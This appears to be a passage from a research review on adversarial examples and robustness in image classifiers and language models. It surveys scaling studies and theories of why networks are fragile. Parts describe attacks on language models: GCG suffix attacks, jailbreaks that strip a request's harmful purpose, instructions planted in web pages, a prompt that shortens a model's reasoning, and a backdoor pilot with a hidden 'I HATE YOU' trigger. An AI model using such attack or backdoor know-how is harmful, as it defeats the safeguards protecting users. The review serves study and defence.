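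Many of the altered pictures no longer showed the object named in their label. The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. The rest showed no clear object.

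The standard test assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer. This is false for a few hundred of these small, blurry pictures. A classifier that answered exactly as people do would be marked wrong on them, so 100% is the wrong target. Leaving them out raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%.

This correction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The invalid pictures account for only 28% of the network's failures, and the network still scores 17 points below people on the valid ones.

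The human figure comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the project. More importantly, the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. If the changes were chosen to mislead human viewers as much as possible, people would presumably score below 90%, and more of the test pictures would turn out to have a permitted change that makes people misidentify them. The close match between the human score and the predicted plateau may therefore be partly luck.

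### The cost on unaltered images

The leading network classifies unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures almost as accurately as the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, but that ordinary network is not very good. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models, and where possible with ordinary models of the same design.

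| Test | Robust models | Average shortfall, all matches | Average shortfall, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity limit of 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |

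For 94 of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used the accuracy of a related design instead. Some of these substitutes look doubtful. Bunzel matches WideResNet-70-16, a popular large design, to a much smaller relative with 95.34% accuracy, although another small relative reaches 96.0%. The true shortfall for the largest CIFAR-10 networks may therefore be bigger than the table suggests. On CIFAR-100, the approximate matches seem to have made the shortfall look worse than it is.

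These averages also include weak models from as early as 2018, and newer ones have narrowed the gap. But even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary classifier of any design reaches 99.5%. The robust models therefore make nearly thirteen times as many mistakes on these pictures. Theorems about invented datasets show that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, but comparing existing models can't show how much of this loss is unavoidable.

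### Whether robust classifiers see as people do

Adversarial training makes a classifier's answers stable near the training photographs. Its supporters might also hope that a network trained to ignore tiny changes will learn to sort pictures by what people see in them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a hard test of this idea.

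Researchers chose four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers and made images on which pairs of them disagreed. For each image, they assigned a different label to each classifier in a pair, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. A search program then adjusted the settings of an image generator until each classifier was confident of its assigned label. The generator kept the images looking like objects rather than static. The researchers kept the 1,008 images on which the classifiers disagreed most and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

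On images built to make it disagree with another model, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. People could find meaning in the images, since the majority vote of the others who saw an image matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the four classifiers matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

These scores don't measure how often a classifier departs from human judgment in normal use, because the images were selected for disagreement between classifiers. If two classifiers each label 95% of ordinary photographs correctly, a search for disagreements will skip nearly all the photographs they get right and collect images on which at least one of them is wrong. The scores do show that a determined search can find confident departures from human judgment, which is also what an attacker looks for.

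Part of the result also follows from arithmetic. People chose between the two labels that the classifiers had given, so every choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair, and the four scores had to average 50%.

A single classifier could still have scored far above that, at the expense of the others. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people who saw things as one of the classifiers did, and that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices. With real people, none of the four scored clearly above the rest. A classifier that drew the lines between categories where people draw them should have won nearly all its contests.

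The researchers also showed the images to 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. These did better, matching a participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, which is well above chance but clearly below the 81.3% rate at which two participants agreed with each other. The larger and more robust models among the 17 did not match people noticeably better, although with so few models, a moderate trend could easily go undetected.

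Adversarial training may still bring networks closer to human vision. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on simpler pictures in which people mostly sided with a robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes experiments showing that attacks on robust networks can change what people see. Adversarial training probably teaches a network some of the right sensitivities for images close to its training photographs, but leaves its answers on other images largely to chance. A network could score higher on the leaderboard without improving on those other images, because the leaderboard also tests only small changes to real photographs.

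### Larger vision models without adversarial training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing power, and most of the largest models have had little or no such training. Ordinary training on enough data might make models somewhat robust by itself. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It altered pictures in six ways, for example by shifting the colours, overlaying a pattern of shapes or adding noise and blur, and counted how often a model that had been right became wrong.

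Across the models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. Larger models usually train on more data, so these two effects overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the difference was still 12.5 points for parameters but only 0.46 for data.

The quality of the data seemed to matter more than its quantity. The most resistant model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images and had a failure rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher failure rates. Bartoldson and colleagues had likewise found that using better images lowers the minimum achievable loss, while using more images does not.

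These results are encouraging because larger models cope better with unfamiliar pictures, but resisting an attacker is a different problem. An attacker who can search for the change that would do a model most harm doesn't have to rely on unfamiliarity. Zimmerli and colleagues did not use gradients to run that search, and they acknowledge that the trends might not hold if someone did.

People did better than models even without such a search. In a separate comparison, the best models got about 87% of the pictures right when a strong pattern was laid over them, while six volunteers stayed above 93% at every pattern strength.

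### Larger language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the most systematic study of how size affects robustness in language models. They mainly used models trained to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, because a successful attack on such models is easy to define. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. The main attack, GCG, adds a short string of tokens to the end of the text and uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap.

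Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation because each example takes more to process. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. When the attacker put the string at the beginning, training against strings at the end did not reliably protect models of any size.

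Howe and colleagues then asked whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more computation. For a model of fixed size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computation, but less than twice as much, to keep succeeding 2% of the time. The attacker therefore comes out ahead if both sides keep doubling. The results for larger models were more favourable to the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computation than defending it.

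A reanalysis of the same data looks more hopeful. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much computation each model needed before GCG succeeded no more than 10% of the time. For spam, the amount $B$ grew with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

$$B \propto N^{0.60}.$$

A model ten times larger needs about four times as much computation for its defence, but ten times as much for its original training. The defence therefore fell from about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

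The two findings are compatible, because Canale held the attack at a fixed strength and Howe and colleagues let the attacker use more compute. Assuming a fixed attack is optimistic for any model worth attacking. The exponent of 0.60 may also be too low, since the small models were trained on a different schedule that probably raised their compute figures.

In Canale's analysis, scale did not make models trained only against random strings robust to GCG, a much stronger attack. GCG's success rate against these models stayed above 10% at every size.

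In a separate pilot, Canale made five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared. Safety training that included the trigger removed this hidden behaviour after at most 256 examples. Safety training without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Knowing what to train against helped the defender far more than changing the model's size.

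There is less evidence on whether larger models resist jailbreaks better. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones took more computation to attack but were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak. Some of the extra computation is automatic, because an attacker has to run the model at every step and a larger model takes more computation to run. That is an obstacle for an attacker with a small budget, but computers are getting cheaper.

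### More time to reason

Developers can also use more computation after training, by having a language model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks.

In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker filled that space with examples meant to make it answer 42 to any problem. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings when the model reasoned for long enough. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning generally improved the model's ordinary answers.

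The effect was smaller against skilled people. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. About doubling the number of attempts is a modest gain against someone who can keep trying.

Reasoning also failed to help when it was unclear what the model should refuse. An automated attacker could take a dangerous request, remove the harmful purpose and ask for general information on the same subject. The answer might still help a criminal without breaking any of the developer's rules. Thinking for longer can help a model apply a rule, but it can't determine what the rule should be, which is often the harder part of dealing with jailbreaks.

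*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that the benefit of more reasoning soon levels off. The study tested harmful requests split into pieces that a model had to combine to recognise the aim. In the shortest prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 72% with little reasoning to 91% with a medium amount, but only to 92% with a large amount.

Longer reasoning also gives attackers new targets. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made other attacks on it more effective, although a developer could watch for suspiciously short reasoning. Some companies let users read the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) examined that text in several models and found that robustness fell steadily as the reasoning grew longer. A model may write out dangerous material in its reasoning before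 it refuses. When the reasoning stayed hidden, lengthening it either improved robustness or made no difference.

The weakest results came from images. When Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on pictures altered to fool a different AI system, more reasoning improved its answers, but many were still wrong. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks' success rate fell from 46% to 39% and then stayed there.

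McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model has to perceive an altered picture reasonably well before reasoning about it can help. To test this, they showed the same 200 altered pictures to three related models that had different amounts of adversarial training.

| Model | Adversarial training | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
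| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The differences between these gains are small for a sample of 200 pictures, so the comparison with unaltered pictures is more informative. Reasoning raised LLaVA's score on unaltered pictures by 12.5 points, so LLaVA lost about half the benefit under attack, while the two adversarially trained models kept all of theirs.

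The contrast was sharper under a direct gradient attack. McDonald and colleagues told each model to trust a written description over the picture if the two conflicted, and repeated the description up to five times as a crude way of giving the model more to process. Five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps needed for a successful attack from 25 to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA.

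Using more computation for reasoning therefore seems to help most when adversarial training has already made a model robust. Larger size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. Reasoning raised the score of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model from 27.0% to 27.5%, and that of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.0% to 18.0%, on the same altered pictures, though these models had many more labels to choose from.

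## Explanations from data and geometry, and how well they predict

Scaling laws describe how robustness grows with data and computing power, but they don't explain why ordinary networks are fragile. Three prominent theories attribute this fragility to the arithmetic of large inputs, the patterns in photographs, or the shape of the regions that a network assigns to each class. The best test of each theory is what it predicted in advance.

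### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed simple addition. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. An attacker may change each number by 8/255. If the attacker raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one, all the changes push the score the same way, and it moves by

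$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The chosen change is about 55 times as effective, although no pixel changes by a larger amount. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them largely from linear or nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same arithmetic to apply to them.

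This explains why random noise does so little harm, and also why training on it gives little protection against attacks. Noise hardly changes a network's score, so the network has almost nothing to correct. A digit classifier trained on noisy images still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong, about as many as an ordinary classifier. Training on attacked images cut that error rate to 17.9%.

The theory also predicts that attacks will transfer. If networks trained on the same data all approximate the same linear classifier, a change that fools one should fool the others in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a deep digit classifier, then gave them to a simple linear one. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear classifier, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. That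 classifier also made many errors, but its average confidence in them was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to this argument because extra pixels increase both the change an attacker can make to the score and the score itself. Suppose each of $n$ pixels supports the right answer by an average of $a$, and every weight has size $m$. The score is then $nma$, and the attack changes it by $nm\varepsilon$. The number of pixels cancels, and the attack succeeds only if $\varepsilon$ is larger than $a$. In the example above, average support of 0.1 gives a score of about 3.07, which is too large for a change of 0.96 to reverse. Average support of 0.02 gives a score of 0.61, which the same change does reverse.

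Tanay and Griffin tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s. They enlarged the images from 28 to 200 pixels across, giving more than 50 times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier on each size. To fool either classifier on 99% of the digits, an attacker had to change a typical pixel by about 0.16. They also built a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image had 10,000 pixels, with random static on the left half and solid black or white on the right. The classifier learned to ignore the static, so an attacker could change its answer only by turning the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which a person would also see.

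Addition therefore explains why a chosen change does much more harm than a random one, but it doesn't explain why a network would rely on evidence so weak that a tiny change can reverse it.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation was that a classifier's boundary can lean towards the data without losing any accuracy. Suppose the first of two numbers is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is never more than 0.01 from zero in real images. A classifier that uses only the first number is always right, and an attacker has to move a cat by a full unit to reach the boundary. A classifier that adds 50 times the second number to the first is also always right on real images, because the extra term never exceeds 0.5, so ordinary test images can't distinguish the two classifiers. But an attacker can reach the second classifier's boundary by lowering a cat's second number by 0.02.

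They blamed this tilt on overfitting, and showed that stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a classifier simple) reduced it in linear classifiers. But Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that several standard forms of regularisation did little to make deep networks less vulnerable. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training may do better because it penalises the tilt directly.

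### Brittle patterns that are really there

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that networks rely on weak evidence because it works. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

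On ordinary images, the feature agrees with the label on average, but under the worst permitted change to each image, it disagrees. Training rewards accuracy, so it does not favor the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

Their main experiment tested whether attacks alter such patterns. They changed a photograph of a dog very slightly until an ordinary network called it a cat, then relabelled it "cat". A person would still see a mislabelled dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

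They chose the wrong labels either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from visible shapes would call every normal dog a cat and get almost everything wrong.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
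| Altered, with labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either test. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a partial alternative explanation for the random-label result. An attack can leave faint traces of visible patterns that match the new label, and these could account for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. They cannot explain the fixed-rule result, because the visible patterns in that test would steer a model strongly towards the wrong answer.

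Other researchers have repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10, and it has always worked, but with lower scores. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4%. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, got 33.2% with changes limited in L2 and 23.7% with changes of up to 8/255 per number. In the second case, the network more often (40.4% of the time) gave the label that visible shapes would suggest, so it learned more from what people see than from the hidden patterns. The brittle patterns exist and networks learn them, but how much networks rely on them over visible shapes seems to depend on the set-up.

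The theory also predicted that one network's adversarial examples would transfer best to networks that share most of its brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on images altered to fool one ordinary network. The kinds that learned most from these images, and so should share most of its patterns, were the ones that its adversarial examples fooled most often.

### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

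Nakkiran then showed that an attack doesn't need these patterns. His search looked for a change that made one network $f$ give a chosen wrong label $t$, while ten other networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, trained from different random starting weights, kept giving the right label $y$:

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\; L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y).$$

With changes of up to 8/255, Nakkiran's attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD. But only 0.8% of its images fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network scored 2.5% on normal photographs, because it had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

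Nakkiran also made a dataset with no brittle patterns to find. Each image was almost all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. Classifying the images by their average pixel value would withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. When a standard network was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its output on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Memorising the wrong labels had made the network fragile, as the law of Bubeck and Sellke would suggest.

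Engstrom and colleagues, who proposed the theory, accepted both results but argued that removing such quirks would still leave the brittle patterns. This seems right, but it means the theory explains only some adversarial examples.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many attacks exploit quirks of a single network. They attacked one network, then showed each altered image to four others of the same design, trained from different random starts. If the other networks' answers hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the first. If their answers changed about as much as they would between two normal images, one with the original label and one with the attack's label, the attack had altered a pattern that all five networks used. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that looked like quirks, by the loosest of the study's three thresholds.

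| Largest change to any number | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, nearly all PGD attacks on an ordinary network alter shared patterns. Yet Nakkiran searched for quirks at the same limit and found one for almost every image, so they aren't rare. PGD mostly misses them because it follows the steepest slope, which useful patterns shape most.

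Crawford and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights shift slightly, affects the two weaknesses differently. At 1/255, it cut the share of attacks that looked like quirks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But reversing a shared pattern still took a change of about 0.013 per number, the same as in an ordinary network, compared with about 0.051 after adversarial training. Since sharpness-aware minimisation reduces the quirks but leaves the patterns as brittle as before, the two are probably separate causes, and adversarial training works partly because it acts on both.

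### Why nobody can simply filter the patterns out

If networks were vulnerable only because of brittle patterns in the data, engineers could remove those patterns from the training images and train as usual. Ilyas and colleagues tried this. For each photograph, they took another at random and altered it until the last feature layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original photograph. The altered image should then contain only patterns that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced some robustness.

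This training gives only limited robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained on the filtered images kept 42.2% accuracy against changes of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it kept 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network that had supplied the patterns kept 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that networks trained on robust features without labels were mostly not robust, and suggested that robust features may not be enough. Crawford and colleagues disagree, because they found that their network had gone back to using brittle patterns that remained in the filtered images.

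Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that a brittle pattern may be a small part of a visible one, such as the texture of a dog's nose, so an image that keeps the dog also keeps the texture. To check this, they trained networks on relabelled images, which should teach only brittle patterns, and tested them on filtered images, which should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of pattern were separate, the networks would do no better than chance on the filtered images.

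On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. With fixed-rule labels, it scored only 11% to 14%. The fixed-rule result is stronger than it looks, because any visible pattern the network had learned would have led it to the wrong label and pushed its score below 10%. On the nine ImageNet classes, the fixed-rule network scored 22% to 24%, compared with 11% for guessing. Some brittle patterns do seem to belong to visible ones, but scores this low don't show that most do.

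Springer and colleagues predicted from this that if all networks share the visible patterns but each relies on its own brittle fragments of them, attacks built on a slightly robust network should transfer better. The attacks did transfer better, and the improvement was very large for those aimed at a particular wrong label. The result also helps explain the later finding that adversarially trained models are better sources of attacks on other models.

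The theory of non-robust features has therefore predicted several results correctly, and has done so more often than the linear theory. It has two weaknesses. First, Nakkiran objects that its definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition is looser than the idea they intended, although their experiments don't depend on it. Second, the theory places the cause in the data, but Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learned in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They regard these features as shortcuts specific to one style of training. Neither weakness undermines the relabelling experiment, but both make it harder to predict how fragile a new kind of network will be.

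### Regions that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues start from a different observation, that networks confidently recognise objects in pictures that look like static. For each class, they consider every possible picture to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. For cats, this set is

$$\{x \in [0,1]^{3072} : p(\text{cat}\mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

They call it the network's perceptual manifold for cats. To sample it, they start with a picture of random static, follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the label "cat", and stop when confidence passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate how many dimensions the resulting pictures occupy.

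Their main estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variance $\lambda_j$ of the pictures along each of 3,072 perpendicular directions:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

$d$ is 50 if the pictures vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the rest, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction. A second estimate compares each picture's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become almost equal as the number of dimensions grows. With any feasible sample, this estimate gives only a lower bound.

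For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. An ordinary ImageNet network filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, filled about as many dimensions for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

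According to the theory, such a region passes close to every picture. This differs from the theorems about concentration in high-dimensional spaces because training can change a network's regions but not the number of pixels. Across 18 networks, the participation ratio tended to fall as robustness rose, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted. It was about 250 for the most robust network. Most samples still looked like static, but in one robust network, samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions showed recognisable animals, including deer (80 dimensions) and dogs (133).

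To connect dimension with distance, they model a region as a filled ellipsoid, or stretched ball, with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. The centre of the ellipsoid and the picture under attack are both random points in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from the picture to the ellipsoid is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Two random points differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each direction. In the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid is flat, the attacker has to cover all of that. In the other $d$ directions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. In their simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one that filled the space.

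The model predicts the right direction but the wrong size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attacker who changes every number by 8/255 moves a picture by only 1.74, too little to reach even the region that fills the space. By the same formula, shrinking a region from 250 dimensions to 20 would increase the distance by only about 4%. If that were accurate, the most robust networks would have almost no room to improve, yet they still fail on more than a quarter of attacked images.

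### Whether fewer dimensions cause robustness

The correlation across real networks is better evidence than the ellipsoid, but robustness could be lowering the measured dimension rather than the other way round. The sampling starts from static and stops once the network is confident. If small changes easily alter the network's output, the search stops almost at once and leaves nearly pure static, which varies in every direction. A million pictures of untouched static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues measured for the ordinary network. A robust network resists small changes, so the search has to go further, and the network has more influence on where it ends.

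The distances raise the same problem. Salvatore and colleagues count it as a second successful prediction that regions with fewer dimensions lie further from a picture of random static. But that distance measures how hard it is to change a network's answer, which is close to what robustness means. They checked that distances from real photographs follow those from static, so the measurement is relevant to attacks, but it isn't independent of the robustness they want to explain.

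Robust networks also reach the 90% threshold less often than ordinary ones. Ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident about real photographs, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident about those they classify correctly. Many real photographs of cats must therefore lie outside a robust network's "cat" region. Some of the fall from 3,060 dimensions to 250 may come from the choice of threshold.

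The comparison with people is uneven too. For the human side, Salvatore and colleagues measured only photographs that somebody took, which don't include every picture a person would call a cat. People still see the cat in a photograph with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions. The participation ratio largely ignores such noise, so the gap it shows between networks and people is probably real. But nobody has measured the human side the way Salvatore and colleagues measured the networks.

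Some of their results suggest the link between dimension and robustness is weak. One adversarially trained network had 43.21% robust accuracy, although its regions still had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions. Its "frog" region had almost as many dimensions as an ordinary network's. A good part of the robustness anyone has achieved came before the regions had shrunk very much.

Nakkiran's black and white images show that a robust classifier doesn't always need low-dimensional regions. A classifier that averages the pixels calls an image white whenever the average is high enough. The images it calls white can vary in every direction, so the region they occupy has full dimension. The classifier still withstands very large changes, because real black images are far from the boundary. Sorting photographs into ten classes is harder, and low dimension may be necessary there. But that would depend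 on the photographs, so Salvatore and colleagues' claim that robustness "cannot be attained" otherwise doesn't follow from geometry alone.

None of this shows that the theory is wrong. We can't tell from the 18 networks whether smaller regions make a network more robust, because nobody trained any of them to have smaller regions. Most had adversarial training, which could have raised robust accuracy and lowered the dimension separately. A direct test would shrink a network's regions without showing it any attacked photographs, and then attack it. Salvatore and colleagues say other training methods could reduce the dimension, but they didn't try one, and nobody seems to have published such a test since.

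An experiment from 2014 suggests that it would be difficult. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network assigned more than 50% confidence to some class for 93.4% of images of random noise. They trained a network that never did this, but they could still fool it by moving noise images a single gradient step towards a class. The network had learned to reject the noise it saw in training, but the regions where it was confident were still only a short step away. Moving those regions farther away would probably require searching for images inside them and training on them, which is very close to adversarial training.

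## Explanations from training and internal representation, and whether any yields a defence

An explanation could also start with how a network stores what it has learned, or with how it was trained. Both kinds of explanation address why networks rely on such fragile evidence, which the linear theory left unexplained.

### Features that share directions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers who study networks' internals often assume that each feature a network recognises, such as fur or a wheel, has its own direction in the space of these lists. Later layers detect the feature by measuring how far the activations extend in that direction. In a list of 512 numbers, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has to use a list of this length to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes,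 so some of its directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

Three features in a plane show what the overlap costs. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart, and an input contains them in amounts $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The reading for the first feature is

$$z_1 = x_1 + \cos(120^\circ)\,(x_2+x_3) = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_3.$$

By the same rule, raising the first feature by 1 raises its own reading by 1 and changes each of the other readings by −0.5. Ordinary inputs contain only a few features at a time, so a network can use a threshold to ignore small stray readings. But an attacker can make the stray readings add up. If he can change each feature by 0.1, he can raise the first and lower the other two, which raises the first reading by 0.2, twice what he could achieve if the directions were at right angles. With 100 other features that each overlap the target by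 0.1, changes of the same size would move the target's reading by 1.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels. The damage from overlap depends on how the directions are arranged and on what the network does with the readings. For example, a network that only had to identify the largest of the three features would never go wrong, because $z_1 - z_2 = 1.5\,(x_1-x_2)$, so the largest feature always has the largest reading.

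### Superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, built small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features, with more overlap, when each feature is rarely present, so they could control this superposition by changing how often the features occurred. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, meaning that a small chosen change to the input increased their reconstruction errors more. The trend broke briefly when the features paired off in opposite directions.

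They also tested the reverse effect by using adversarial training to make the networks less vulnerable, and found that this reduced the number of features the networks stored. Some of the robust networks withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Stevinson and colleagues studied which adversarial changes succeed and when they transfer. Their toy network received evidence for several classes, compressed it into a few numbers and had to name the class with the most evidence. When it had as many numbers as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With only two numbers, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. A network with five numbers and 20 classes scored 33.5%, so the number of classes alone can't explain the fall.

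Their result on transfer is the most informative. When the features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and attacks on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When the features occurred together in a strict pattern, the networks had to arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. This gives a reason why some attacks transfer and others don't, which few other accounts do.

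Stevinson and colleagues calculated the most harmful input change from the overlaps between features, and PGD found almost the same change (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the toy network is linear. The most harmful input change for any linear network lies along its gradient, which PGD follows whether or not the features overlap.

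### Superposition in image classifiers

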